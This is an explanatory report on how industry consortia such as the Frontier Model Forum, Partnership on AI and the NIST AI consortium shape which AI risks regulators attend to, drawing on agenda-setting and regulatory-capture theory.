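# Industry consortia and agenda-setting in AI safety policy

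## What is an industry consortium, and what is agenda-setting?

An industry consortium is an organisation through which competing companies act together on a shared problem. Some also have governments and other parties as members. Many industries have consortia, now including artificial intelligence (AI). One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable AI models. Depending on their type, consortia publish research, write technical standards, advise officials or lobby legislatures.

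Agenda-setting is influence over which problems decision-makers take up and how they define them, rather than over the decision itself. Companies that know more about a technology than any ministry can shape much of the agenda before anyone drafts a rule. This matters in AI safety because the possible harms differ so much. Fraud with cloned voices happens every day, while an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a whole country has never happened but might do more damage than years of fraud. Officials have limited staff and time, so what they choose to study and measure early may determine which harms the later rules cover.

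### Five forms of coalition

In a company-only forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, rival firms share research and agree on practices. A trade association represents its industry to government and the public, and lobbying is a large part of its work. A technical standards committee writes specifications, for instance on how to test a product or document its risks, under the procedures of a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A public-private consortium is a joint programme between companies and a government agency. For example, 14 American chipmakers set up Sematech in 1987 to research chip manufacturing, with the Defense Department paying about half the cost. A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory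 Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a similar organisation for AI.

| Form | Who pays | Who votes | Whom its output binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-only forum | Member companies, through dues | Member companies, usually through a board | Nobody in law; members may bind themselves by agreement |
| Trade association | Member companies, often according to size | Members, or a board drawn from them | Nobody |
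| Technical standards committee | Participants, who cover their experts' time; fees and sales support the host body | At ISO, national standards bodies; elsewhere, companies or individual experts | Nobody, until a law, contract or regulator requires the standard |
| Public-private consortium | Government and companies, in money or staff time | Varies; the agency often keeps the final say over what it publishes | The partners, within the terms of their agreement |
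| Self-regulatory organisation | Member companies, through fees | Usually a board that mixes industry and outside members | Members, on pain of fines or expulsion |

A standard that is not itself law can gain some legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Few companies will give up that presumption and work out their own proof of compliance. Votes can also give a misleading picture of who shaped a standard, because national bodies at ISO vote on a text that a working group of experts, many of them company employees, has already written. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

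Trade associations bind nobody, but they can still influence policy because officials may take an association's position for the view of a whole industry. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. One expert called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, since governments so often defer to it. Two others, both working in European civil society, said that larger corporations may have more control over what an association decides. If so, officials may be mistaking the views of the biggest members for industry consensus.

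A self-regulatory organisation's power over its members depends on the law behind it. FINRA's rules bind because federal law obliges nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of the rules before they take effect. A body without such a law can expel a member, but the member can stay in business.

### Power over what never comes up

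The idea that power includes control of the agenda came out of a debate about who held power in American towns. Sociologists who studied local politics in the 1950s kept finding that a small elite ran things, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. The political scientists looked at actual decisions and asked who had prevailed. In a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl proposed a rough test of a person's power based on how often they got an important policy started despite opposition or vetoed someone else's.

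Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this test detects only one of power's two faces, which is taking part openly in a decision and winning it. The other is helping to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep some issues from becoming public. Where this works best, there is no decision for a researcher to examine. Their example was New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents that Dahl had thought nearly powerless because it neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would object to. They added that people who dominate in this way may be unaware of it because nobody has seriously challenged them.

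A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named this process nondecision-making, the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It differs from deciding not to act, because in that case the issue has at least been raised. Their example comes from an earlier study of a small town called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most leading posts. They therefore kept their grievances to themselves, and nobody had to decide against them.

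Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but held that a researcher can observe a latent issue and the bias in values and procedures that suppresses it. This approach works for Springdale, where researchers could find people with complaints, but less well for a disaster that has not happened yet and so has no victims to complain. In that case, a researcher needs other evidence that the issue could have been raised, such as a technical paper that described it, a dissenting member of the consortium, or a foreign regulator that took it up. Without such evidence, any subject missing from an agenda could be mistaken for a suppressed one.

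The 1963 paper also distinguishes between power, influence and authority. In its terms, power requires a conflict of interests and the threat of a sanction, while influence changes someone's course of action without any threat. Authority exists where someone complies because the request is reasonable by their own values. If a government agency adopts a forum's method for testing AI models because its staff find the method sound, the forum has authority. If the agency adopts it for fear that the companies will otherwise stop giving it access to their models, the companies have exercised power. An outsider who has only the published test cannot tell which happened, because the test is identical in both cases.

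### How problems reach the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz explained how issues stay off the agenda. The American political scientist John Kingdon asked how they get onto it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of federal health and transport policy. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes his answer as three streams that run more or less independently.

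- **Problems.** Policymakers can attend to only a tiny fraction of the problems before them, and their attention lurches from one to another, often after a dramatic event.
- **Policies.** Workable solutions take a long time to develop. Specialists propose them, amend them and gradually get used to them, a process that Kingdon called softening.
- **Politics.** Policymakers need a motive and an opportunity to act. The national mood, pressure from interest groups or a change of government can supply them.

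Significant policy change happens when the three streams meet during a short opening called a policy window. The people who bring them together are called policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change. They often start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to.

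Attention shifts in days but solutions take years to develop, so whoever has a finished proposal when an issue gains attention has a large advantage. If an AI system causes a serious accident and a minister must announce something within a month, a consortium with a worked-out scheme for reporting incidents can offer it. A university group that would need two years to design a licensing system will have nothing ready in time, even if licensing would have been the better answer.

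Whether a crisis changes the agenda depends on such things as how clear its causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise, according to work by Thomas Birkland cited in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé's (2026) review for the Brookings Institution. A standing consortium is one such group. Kingdon thought that entrepreneurs could do only so much, and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Signé also reports a newer argument, by Khanal and colleagues (2025), that the largest technology companies no longer fit this comparison because they work in all three streams at once: they play up some issues over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

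Kingdon's framework is widely cited, but its record as a tested theory is patchy. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 studies, drawn mainly from a list that a specialist had chosen to show the approach at its best, and judged only a small number theoretically sophisticated. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which 334 applied it. They also report the complaint that researchers don't define or measure its terms consistently. The streams are a good guide to what to look for in a particular case but a poor basis for predicting its outcome.

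### Lobbying and regulatory capture

A refinement of Kingdon's account helps distinguish agenda-setting from ordinary lobbying. According to Signé, Herweg and colleagues (2015) divided the policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a solution join to form a proposal, and a decision window, in which supporters try to get the proposal adopted. Lobbying on a known bill belongs to the decision window. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed cited Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A bill already existed by then, so a reader could compare successive drafts. Agenda-setting leaves fewer traces because it mostly happens before there is a draft. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a meeting about a bill can also change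 what officials think the bill is for.

The experts raised agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence, in 15 of 17 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13. These counts reflect what the experts thought mattered at the time and do not measure how much any policy changed. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. They stress that both conditions must hold. A rule that serves the public well is not capture, even if companies talked an agency into it, and neither is a bad rule that an agency wrote without their help. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. Carrigan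 and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. The industry's intent and action must turn regulation away from the public interest, consistently or repeatedly. Suppose companies sincerely believe their own safety tests cover everything important, and an agency adopts those tests and misses a serious danger. That could be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, but probably not under Carpenter and Moss's, because the companies didn't intend to turn regulation away from the public interest. It is still close to the unwitting dominance that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind.

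Either way, someone has to define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed, and treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. This approach is sensible for an agency with a settled mandate, but it helps little at the agenda-setting stage, when there may be no statute yet. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews.

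Company participation in policymaking is weak evidence of capture, because officials need technical knowledge that often exists only inside the firms. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Most of their interviewees did not think that US AI policy had yet been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Agenda-setting by companies can also benefit the public, for example when a company warns a regulator about a danger in its own products.

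### Routine harm and catastrophic failure

Routine harm, such as fraud, minor injuries or offensive output, occurs often enough for people to count it and learn from it. A catastrophic failure is a rare event with very large losses, and its past frequency is a poor guide to future risk. The two can be equally serious on average and still look quite different to an official who relies on recorded data.

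Suppose that one kind of AI-enabled fraud strikes 1,000 times a year and costs $1 million each time. Suppose also that an AI-caused catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected losses are the same:

- Fraud: 1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion a year
- Catastrophe: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the frauds are independent of one another, chance alone will typically move the yearly count up or down by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a rule that halves the fraud will show up clearly in the next year's figures. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 99% (0.999 to the tenth power). At one in 100 a year, it is still about 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe is little evidence of which rate is correct. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence,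 that the yearly chance is no higher than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

Precursors partly address this problem. A precursor is a lesser event or near miss that shares causes with a catastrophe and that people can count before one happens. If one precursor in 1,000 grows into the catastrophe above, there should be about one precursor a year to investigate. But this estimate depends on the ratio, which nobody can measure until some near misses have turned into disasters.

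People who argue about AI often sort its dangers into near-term and long-term ones. These labels describe when a harm may come rather than how often, so a near-term harm need not be routine. The catastrophe in the example is not routine, but it is as likely next year as in any later year. Minor collisions involving a delivery robot that is not yet on sale are a routine harm that still lies in the future.

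The arithmetic is also relevant to Kingdon's problem stream. Signé, summarising work by Cairney and Zahariadis, lists sudden changes in social indicators and dramatic events among the things that push a problem up the agenda. Officials get new figures on fraud every year, but they have no comparable evidence of a catastrophe before it happens unless someone has looked for precursors. They would therefore probably favour routine harms even if no company ever spoke to them, and a consortium can be credited or blamed only for any emphasis beyond that.

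## Which coalitions work on AI safety, and who runs them?

Whether a coalition adds an emphasis of its own depends partly on who may join it, who pays for it and who chooses its topics. The AI coalitions differ widely on all three. Half the directors of the Partnership on AI must come from outside business, while every director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) works for a member company. In the consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, officials pick both the members and the topics.

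Many of the American bodies fall into one of two tax categories. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, which can take tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, such as a chamber of commerce or trade association. It exists to advance the common interests of a line of business and may lobby freely.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined within months. The partnership is a 501(c)(3). Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The board approves the overall research strategy and every application to become a partner, but directors don't decide what individual projects conclude. The partnership's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow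 diversity of voices on board* describes a later revision that kept the balance and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. The BBC's director of research and development has since replaced Apple's director of AI research as chair, the Partnership on AI announced.

Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't use it to buy influence over a particular programme. This is a reasonable safeguard against pressure from one funder, but it protects less against pressure from companies as a group, because the Partnership would lose more than half its income if they all left.

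Partnership on AI had 128 partners in 16 countries by the end of 2024, according to its *Annual report 24* (2025). Its current list of partners includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its criticism of large technology companies. The Korea AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, is also on the list, but Anthropic is not.

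Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in 2020 after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes. It also wrote that the partners' radically different views had led to outputs it could not use. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership could not take that position.

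The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that it was working closely with companies to change their behaviour and that nobody can rush a consensus among such diverse groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Lyons may have been right about the pace, but more time would not have settled the dispute over facial recognition, because a body that seeks agreement between companies that develop a technology and groups that want to ban it is unlikely ever to recommend the ban, even if those groups have seats and votes. The Partnership did firmly oppose the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial.

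### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby. In *Our mission*, the Forum describes itself as a 501(c)(6) non-profit that provides public benefits and does not lobby. It therefore has the legal form of a trade association, but its policy is not to do the lobbying that trade associations are best known for.

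Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 names six directors, one from each company. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Several of the people who oversee the Forum's research therefore also handle their own companies' relations with governments or the public, though this doesn't show that they use the Forum to lobby.

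The Frontier Model Forum's founders originally planned to give outsiders a role. *Our purpose*, its launch text, said that an advisory board with diverse backgrounds would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In 2024 its *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field. By September 2026 the Forum had dropped the promise from its description of its governance, which now mentions only the executive director and the operating board. Outside experts do take part in the Forum's work. Its biosafety group, for example, has held regular meetings with specialists from outside the companies, who attend as guests.

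#### Who can join

Members of the Forum must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or an assessment of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leaders by several months and still qualify, but a university, a charity or a business that only uses AI cannot.

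The 2024 rules in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required more than ability. An applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. A developer that considered talk of severe AI risk exaggerated could not join without saying otherwise in public, so the members' agreement that such risks are real is partly a result of the entry conditions.

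Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Split equally among the six companies, the 2025 figure would have been about $500,000 each, which is little money for companies of this size. The Forum's technical reports depend on the experience of the staff who build and test the models, which is scarcer than money.

#### The AI Safety Fund

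The AI Safety Fund is a $12 million research grant programme that began in late 2023. The four founding companies contributed to it, along with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test as well as the companies, so an agency that becomes worried about this danger already has a test it can use.

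The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, originally managed the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies that helped pay for research into the dangers of their own products now also oversee the body that awards the grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and there is no longer an manager independent of the industry involved in deciding which bottlenecks are urgent.

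#### Sharing information about threats

In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to tell one another about problems specific to frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. An example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.
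- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

The agreement is voluntary, but all six members have joined it. A company that finds a new jailbreak has a reason to keep it from competitors, and sharing it with them may break antitrust law. The Forum therefore set up legal and technical arrangements that keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules.

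The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* gives neither the number of items shared nor an example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a jailbreak lets others use it. But a count would reveal little, and without one outsiders can't tell how much members share.

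The founders gave the Forum a mandate to share information among industry, governments and civil society, but so far the agreement covers only the member companies. The Forum next plans a trial with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, and intends to add channels to governments "as needed". For now, officials see only the shared information that the companies choose to pass on. In March 2025 the Forum published a scheme for deciding which results of biological safety tests to make public, which to share with trusted experts and which to keep private.

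The companies have also used the Forum to address a problem with large commercial stakes. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Hindustan Times story, reports that the three firms share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs in violation of their terms of service. One person familiar with US officials' estimates said this costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The companies also argue that copied models can lack the original safeguards, which would make distillation a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Under the Forum's structure, only the companies have a say in how much attention it gives the problem.

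#### Advice without lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026. It also lists five formal comments to the US government. Four went to NIST or its AI institute, on subjects such as model misuse and AI agent security. The fifth was a response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

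On 4 June 2026 Meserole testified before a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. He was one of four witnesses, according to the committee's *The AI Security Landscape*. The others were a Google vice president, the head of a security start-up and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Google was therefore represented both directly and through the Forum.

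Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told the subcommittee that he would not advocate or lobby for specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public. He argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

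None of this was lobbying in the legal sense, because the US Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a congressional committee or a written reply to an agency's public request for comments as a lobbying contact. Meserole also took no position on a bill. But advice to prefer existing voluntary channels to new institutions narrows the range of solutions that a legislator will think sensible, which is agenda-setting as the term is used here. The Forum's policy against lobbying keeps it out of fights over the text of particular bills but leaves it free to influence earlier stages of policymaking. To the Forum's credit, its comments and testimony are public, so anyone can compare them with what officials later do.

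Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want a body with more authority over developers. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The NIST consortium

In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which would support the new US AI Safety Institute with research on measuring and testing AI. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reports that more than 600 organisations showed interest and NIST chose about 200. Members paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Most probably spend more than that on the staff time needed to participate usefully.

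NIST (2024) published the first membership list, which included Amazon, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour. It also included a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, and the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The Frontier Model Forum was also a member, so some companies were represented both directly and through the Forum.

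Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. The members have no board through which they could outvote the agency. It is hard to say what they achieved in the first two years. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

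The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST also gave it a broader remit that includes innovation and the adoption of American AI, and called for new members to join the more than 280 it already had. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

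A change in the consortium's stated purpose shows how much control the government has. In the 2023 founding notice, reposted as NIST's *Federal Register Notice* (2025), the purpose was to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. In the new notice, NIST (2026) kept most of the sentence but shortened the quoted phrase to "the development and use of AI", following a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan. Existing members did not vote on the change. NIST asked them to sign an amendment to their agreements or leave.

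Some work on severe dangers continues under the new wording, as one of the six task groups is a revived group on chemical and biological security. Another group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing AI that NIST will give private standards bodies as a starting point. The Forum had already sent NIST comments on an outline of such a standard in September 2025. People who help write a first draft have an advantage over those who can only object later. Company experts have a similar advantage in ISO's working groups.

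NIST also controls what members may say in public about the consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lets them use one approved statement about their role and repost NIST's announcements. It tells members who plan an opinion article to send the draft to NIST for clearance. NIST alone will decide which members take part in research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

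### Technical alliances and trade associations

MLCommons grew out of a project that measured the speed of AI hardware and software, and became a formal organisation in 2020. Its members are mainly technology companies, with some academics, and its founding board had directors from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia as well as a Harvard professor. In 2023 it formed a working group on AI safety, which produced AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. A benchmark can set an agenda without recommending any policy, because developers and officials tend to watch whatever has a score. The choice of hazards to include therefore matters more than the board's formal powers.

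The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were its leading sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the other founders. Sponsors fund the coalition and sit on its governing board, while a technical committee oversees the work. Much of that work is public, so programmers with no connection to a sponsor can suggest changes to documents. Starting a new line of work is harder because it needs support from the people who run the project.

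IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations, to promote open-source AI. It now has two parts, a community that is a 501(c)(3) and an industry association that is a 501(c)(6). According to the AI Alliance, any organisation can join the community without a fee if it contributes time, talent or other resources to at least one working group or project. The industry association is for commercial organisations, which pay dues. The split separates open technical collaboration from the representation of business interests, though a company can belong to both parts.

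General technology trade associations, such as the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance in the United States, have no special mandate for safety, but they lobby on AI laws. US law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports that name the bills they worked on, the agencies they lobbied and the sums involved, so outsiders can trace an association's work on a particular bill.

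These associations, or groups linked to them, also join bodies with a broader membership. The Bank Policy Institute joined the NIST consortium, and a foundation linked to the Business Software Alliance is a partner in the Partnership on AI. A company that belongs to several bodies can support technical work in one while its trade association lobbies on the same subject. Small charities rarely have the staff to follow all these bodies.

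### Who can put an issue forward

| Body | Members | Who pays | Who decides | Role of government | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 128 companies, non-profits, universities and others in 2024 | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% in 2025 | A board with equal numbers from companies and non-profits; it leaves project findings to others | No reserved seats | Guidance and reports |
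| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Members, through fees; philanthropists also support the AI Safety Fund | A board of member companies' staff | Outside the body; receives its advice | Technical reports, grants, private threat-sharing |
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations | NIST and members; members' fee was $1,000 a year in 2024 | NIST | Runs it | Draft standards and test methods |
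| MLCommons | Mainly technology companies, some academics | Members | A board; working groups design the benchmarks | No formal control | Benchmarks |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsoring companies and outside contributors | Sponsors | A sponsors' board and a technical committee | No formal control | Security guidance and tools |
| AI Alliance | Companies, universities and non-profits | Dues in the association; members' time and resources in the community | Its leadership; working groups carry out projects | No formal control | Open-source projects |
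| Lobbying trade associations | Companies | Members, through dues | Members or a board | The target of their lobbying | Policy positions and lobbying |

Suppose a small research charity discovers a new way for AI agents to escape their operators' control and wants a coalition to study it. It can apply to the Partnership on AI and, if the board admits it, raise the subject with companies and other non-profits. It can apply to NIST, but the work must fit a task group that officials have approved. It could also join the AI Alliance's community for free and look for a working group willing to take up the subject.

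The charity can't join the Frontier Model Forum because it doesn't build frontier models, so it has no right to propose anything there. It would have to interest the staff or a member company, or win a grant from the AI Safety Fund if the subject matched a call for proposals. A member company that had made the same discovery, with the same evidence, could bring it to its own director on the operating board.

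The Forum is also where the discovery might do the most good, since its members could test their own models for the problem within days. A broad membership makes it easier to raise a subject but brings in more people who can block an agreement on it, as Access Now found. The Forum's narrow membership makes agreement easier but leaves out people who might ask for something the members don't want.

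A dissenting member could show that a coalition had suppressed a topic, but dissent in these bodies rarely becomes public. The Forum publishes little about its internal deliberations, NIST restricts its members' statements, and VentureBeat noted in 2020 that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Access Now's letter is useful partly because the organization had already decided to leave.

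## How can a coalition change which risks regulators attend to?

Little of what happens inside these coalitions becomes public, but researchers know more about how companies reach officials. A single company can use most of the routes below, but a coalition makes some cheaper, because members share the cost, and others more persuasive, because officials hear the same answer from a whole industry.

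### Defining the problem

An official who is new to AI first needs a list of dangers, and a consortium can shape that list by choosing the topics of a workshop. Suppose it invites the official to a workshop with sessions on fraud and biased output. The official writes a briefing under those two headings, and the agency hires staff to work on them. The briefing omits other dangers because they had no session, even though nobody at the workshop argued that they were unimportant.

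A British policy expert told Wei and colleagues that companies host workshops and presentations to shape which AI harms get attention. An AI ethics researcher said that, as a result, discussion centres on text and image generation, while uses in policing, surveillance and war are ignored. Experts in three interviews said that companies push for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. This matters for catastrophic failure because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever product contains it. A regulator organised around hiring software and medical devices may have nobody responsible for such a model.

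Companies can also define the problem as technical. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Officials need technical detail to write a workable rule, but people debating the right error rate for a system have already skipped the question of whether anyone should deploy it.

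Companies get more chances than others to frame risks for policymakers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), members of the European Parliament held 66% of their meetings on AI that year with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its figures don't show what anyone said in the meetings or whether it changed members' priorities.

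### Metrics and default standards

Legislators often require a system to be "safe" or "fair" and leave others to decide how to measure that. A coalition with a finished test can save an agency months of work, but dangers the test leaves out will probably get less attention. The ethics researcher's example was demographic diversity in generated images. The researcher said companies present this as the great goal of AI ethics, though it covers only a small part of the problems.

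A company's own practice can become the default in the same way. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Two years later, California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as several already did voluntarily. The voluntary frameworks helped put rare catastrophes on the agenda, but they also meant that the law started from what leading companies already did. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies may want such rules because the rules add little to their costs and force competitors to catch up.

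Officials can also refuse a default. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission decided that companies could not use it to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. One reason was that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it means the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind well by protecting itself against lawsuits while its product continued to harm people.

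### Doing officials' work for them

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if lobbying is meant to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists do this to help their allies, who care about more issues than they have time to work on. The help includes research, political intelligence and draft text. The paper compares it to a matching grant, in which a donor adds money to whatever the recipient spends on a chosen purpose. The legislator's views stay the same, but they can do more on one issue with the same time and effort.

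Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours for AI policy and cares equally about fraud and catastrophic failure. It spends 20 hours on each, and an hour produces one unit of progress on either. An industry coalition then offers an hour of ready-made work for every hour the office spends on fraud, so each of those hours now produces two units.

| How the office responds | Hours on fraud | Hours on catastrophe | Progress on fraud | Progress on catastrophe |
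|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps the same split | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Moves to where its time goes furthest | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Decides that fraud is now in hand | 15 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

The subsidy raises progress on fraud in every case, but work on catastrophe can fall, stay the same or rise. A coalition that helps with a routine problem therefore doesn't necessarily crowd out work on a rare one. The effect depends on whether the office responds to the help by doing more on fraud or by turning to something else.

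The same logic applies to agencies. When company experts help NIST draft a standard on testing AI, that standard progresses faster than work on subjects for which nobody has offered help. The Frontier Model Forum's published work on biological risks is also a subsidy, because it makes a potentially catastrophic danger easier for officials to study.

### Lending and hiring staff

Outside organisations can also subsidise an office by paying for its staff. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding and that companies can provide the money instead. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office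 less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. It may lead the office to drop ambitious ideas as well as unworkable ones, and an office without other technical advice will find it hard to tell which it has dropped.

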